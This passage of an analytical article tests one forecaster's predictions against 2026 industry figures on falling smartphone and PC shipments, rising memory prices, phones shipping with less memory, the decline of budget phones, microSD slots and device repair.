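| Quarter of 2026 | Phones shipped (million) | Change from a year earlier |
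|---|---|---|
| First | 289.7 | −4.1% |
| Second | 276.3 | −7.4% |
| Third | 255.3 | −22.0% |
| Total | 821.3 | About −11.5% |

Other firms found a similar fall in the third quarter. Counterpoint put it at 20%, according to Rojas (2026) in *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*. Omdia also put it at 20%, with a count of 254.7 million phones, according to Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*. Omdia's and IDC's 2026 counts are almost the same, so their percentages differ mainly because their 2025 counts differ.

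Makers shipped about 107 million fewer phones in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. IDC's full-year estimate is 1.09 billion phones, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). Gangwar gives the estimate as 1.0 billion, which doesn't fit a 14% fall. To reach 1.09 billion, makers would have to ship about 269 million phones in the fourth quarter, 20% fewer than the 336.3 million that IDC (2026) counted for the fourth quarter of 2025.

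That would make the fall for the year about 177 million phones, below Pua's range. Counterpoint estimated an almost identical fall of 13.9%, which IANS reported on 25 November in *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). IDC's February forecast was closer to these estimates than Pua's, although Pua would have been right if IDC's August forecast of 212 million fewer phones had been correct.

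IDC had expected the second half to be worse than it now appears. In August it forecast a 27.2% drop for those six months, but the drop in the third quarter was 22%. Part of the difference may be temporary. IDC found that some phone makers had raised their production plans, despite slow sales, because they expected parts to be scarcer in 2027. Building phones early adds to the 2026 total but may reduce the number built the next year.

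Pua looks more accurate if he meant a yearly fall over several years, as heise's wording suggests. IDC expects 953 million phones in 2027, which is 314 million fewer than in 2025. Shipments in 2026 and 2027 would therefore average about 245 million below the 2025 level. Counterpoint expects a fall of only 6% in 2027. Applying its percentages for 2026 and 2027 to IDC's 2025 total gives an average shortfall of about 209 million. Both averages are within Pua's range, but they depend on forecasts for 2027.

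Pua predicted a sharp fall for PCs but gave no number. Gartner (2026) counted 62.8 million PCs shipped in the first quarter, up 4%, but called the increase "artificially inflated" because makers and shops were stocking up before prices rose. In the third quarter, shipments fell 20.1% from a year earlier, from 78.5 million to 62.7 million, according to IDC figures in *IDC report shows worldwide PC shipments dropped 20.1% in Q3 2026* (Silva, 2026). *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% as Lenovo Keeps Its Q3 Market Lead* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a lower count of 57 million but nearly the same percentage fall.

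IDC expects 255 million PCs for the whole year, a fall of 13.9%, or about 41 million. That is large enough to count Pua's prediction as correct, although it was easier to get right because he gave no number.

The evidence on televisions is more indirect. By October, television makers had cut their eMMC orders to a minimum. Those orders don't show how many televisions they built, since a factory can use chips it already has. They also don't show whether shoppers paid 30% more for a television. The figures for phones don't prove that Pua's price forecast was right about televisions too.

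### Weak demand or short supply?

Average phone prices rose while sales fell, which points to higher costs or a shortage of parts. If people had only lost interest in phones, makers would probably have cut prices. It is harder to tell whether a particular sale was lost because the maker could not get memory or because shoppers refused to pay the price. Both result from expensive memory, but only a lack of chips would stop a production line in the way Pua described.

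By autumn, PC makers had enough finished machines in stock to fill most fourth-quarter orders. Makers that are short of chips sell everything they can build, while unsold devices pile up when shoppers find them too expensive. The high stocks, together with the Acer chairman's view that parts were getting easier to find, therefore suggest that price was by then a bigger obstacle than supply for large PC brands.

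Timing also distorts the PC figures. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) attributes the third-quarter drop both to supply limits and to a "pull-in hangover", because shops and distributors had bought early. A shop that orders 100 laptops in May instead of August raises the second-quarter figure and lowers the third-quarter one, even if it sells the same number to customers. Some of the 20.1% fall therefore reflects earlier buying rather than weak demand or a shortage in the third quarter.

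The evidence for phones is mixed. Counterpoint reported that component shortages had disrupted shipments, and TrendForce found that phone makers' DRAM allocations were still tight in the fourth quarter even though they were building fewer phones. Omdia emphasized that buyers were resisting higher prices, particularly in poorer countries, and that retailers were reluctant to restock because each phone now tied up more of their money. The phone makers that raised their production plans must have expected to get at least some extra memory.

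Sales to customers also fell in China, where phone sales during November's Singles' Day promotions were 22% lower than a year earlier, according to 快科技. Shops had a strong incentive to sell their stock during one of the year's biggest discount seasons, so the drop fits weak demand better than a shortage of phones, though it may also reflect a lack of cheap models.

Omdia found that Apple's shipments held steady in the third quarter and Samsung's fell by 5%, while Xiaomi's fell by 29% and Oppo's by 39%. Apple and Samsung have better access to memory than their rivals and more customers who can afford an expensive phone. Either advantage could explain the gap, and comparing the companies doesn't show which one does.

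IDC expected phones with Huawei's HarmonyOS operating system to nearly triple to 51 million in 2026, and credited the company's restraint on prices. That would suggest people were still willing to buy phones if makers kept them affordable. But Huawei was also moving its own customers to HarmonyOS from an Android-based system, so some of this growth is probably existing customers being counted in a new category, which would also exaggerate the decline in Android phones.

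Memory costs clearly caused much of the fall in shipments, but the figures don't show exactly how much came from chip shortages and how much from buyers' reluctance. They give only limited support to Pua's account of factories stopping for lack of one part. Counterpoint reported that contract manufacturers had reduced capacity after the big Android brands cut their orders, which is a planned slowdown rather than a sudden halt.

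### Less memory and fewer cheap phones

Pua told Free Malaysia Today that budget phones might come with less RAM and storage to keep them affordable. IDC made a similar forecast around the same time. iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026* gives IDC's example of a phone that had 12 gigabytes of RAM and 256 gigabytes of storage, and might now have 8 and 128 at the same price. By November, Counterpoint was reporting that phone makers had made these kinds of cuts. PC brands had also fitted smaller SSDs, so Pua was right about the direction, though Counterpoint's report doesn't give the size of the cuts.

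The average amount of memory in a phone could still rise without disproving Pua's prediction. Counterpoint also expected makers to offer fewer low-memory versions and to raise their minimum specifications. Suppose a company sells equal numbers of phones with 4, 8 and 12 gigabytes of RAM, an average of 8. If it drops the 4-gigabyte phone, cuts the 12-gigabyte one to 10, and sells equal numbers of the two remaining models, the average rises to 9, although no model has gained memory.

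The decline of cheap phones is the best documented of his smaller predictions. Makers shipped 173 million phones under $100 in 2025, according to Popal, Jeronimo and Reith. Shipments of these phones fell by almost 60% year over year in the second quarter of 2026, and IDC expected an even faster fall in the second half. IDC's analysts had already called such phones permanently uneconomical in February.

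The number of phones priced under $200 is expected to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. IDC had previously forecast 285 million for 2027, a figure that Gangwar mistakenly gives as a forecast for 2026. These figures count phones by price, so a model that rises from $180 to $210 leaves the group even if it is still on sale, and the fall doesn't show how many models companies have dropped. Counterpoint does list the withdrawal of low-margin models among phone makers' responses to the shortage. Whether models are withdrawn or become more expensive, a buyer with $180 has fewer phones to choose from.

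### MicroSD slots and repair

Pua also thought some phone brands "might even bring back" microSD card slots so that people could add storage. This makes sense for phone makers because a slot costs little and lets them fit less flash, leaving customers to decide whether to buy more. It would not help with RAM, because a memory card is far too slow to replace it.

The customer might not save much either, because microSD cards also contain NAND flash. The price of the standard chip for memory cards had risen 14-fold by the autumn, so a slot mostly moves the cost from the maker to the user, though it would still help someone who already owns a card. Many budget Android phones never lost their slots, so a few new models with one would be weak evidence for the prediction. A better test would be to compare the share of new phones with a slot in 2026 with the share in 2025.

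Pua had predicted on television that people would repair more devices. There is good evidence that they were keeping devices longer. IDC reported in October that many phone buyers were doing so as higher prices reached the shops. Counterpoint expected the shrinking choice of phones under $200 to lead some people to delay upgrades or buy refurbished phones. But people can keep a phone longer without repairing it, since many three-year-old phones still work well and their owners may put up with a weak battery. Sales of spare parts or repair shops' income would be better evidence of more repair.

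One customer in AFP's report behaved much as Pua expected. Henry Wong, an investment banker in Hong Kong, added RAM to his old laptop instead of buying a new one, and it ran so well that he no longer wanted a replacement. However, he was upgrading a working computer, and he had to pay the higher price for RAM.

Charles Brousse, who builds custom PCs, said the shortage was pushing people towards cheap laptops instead of desktops, which can last up to ten years. Those buyers spend less now but may have to replace the whole machine sooner.
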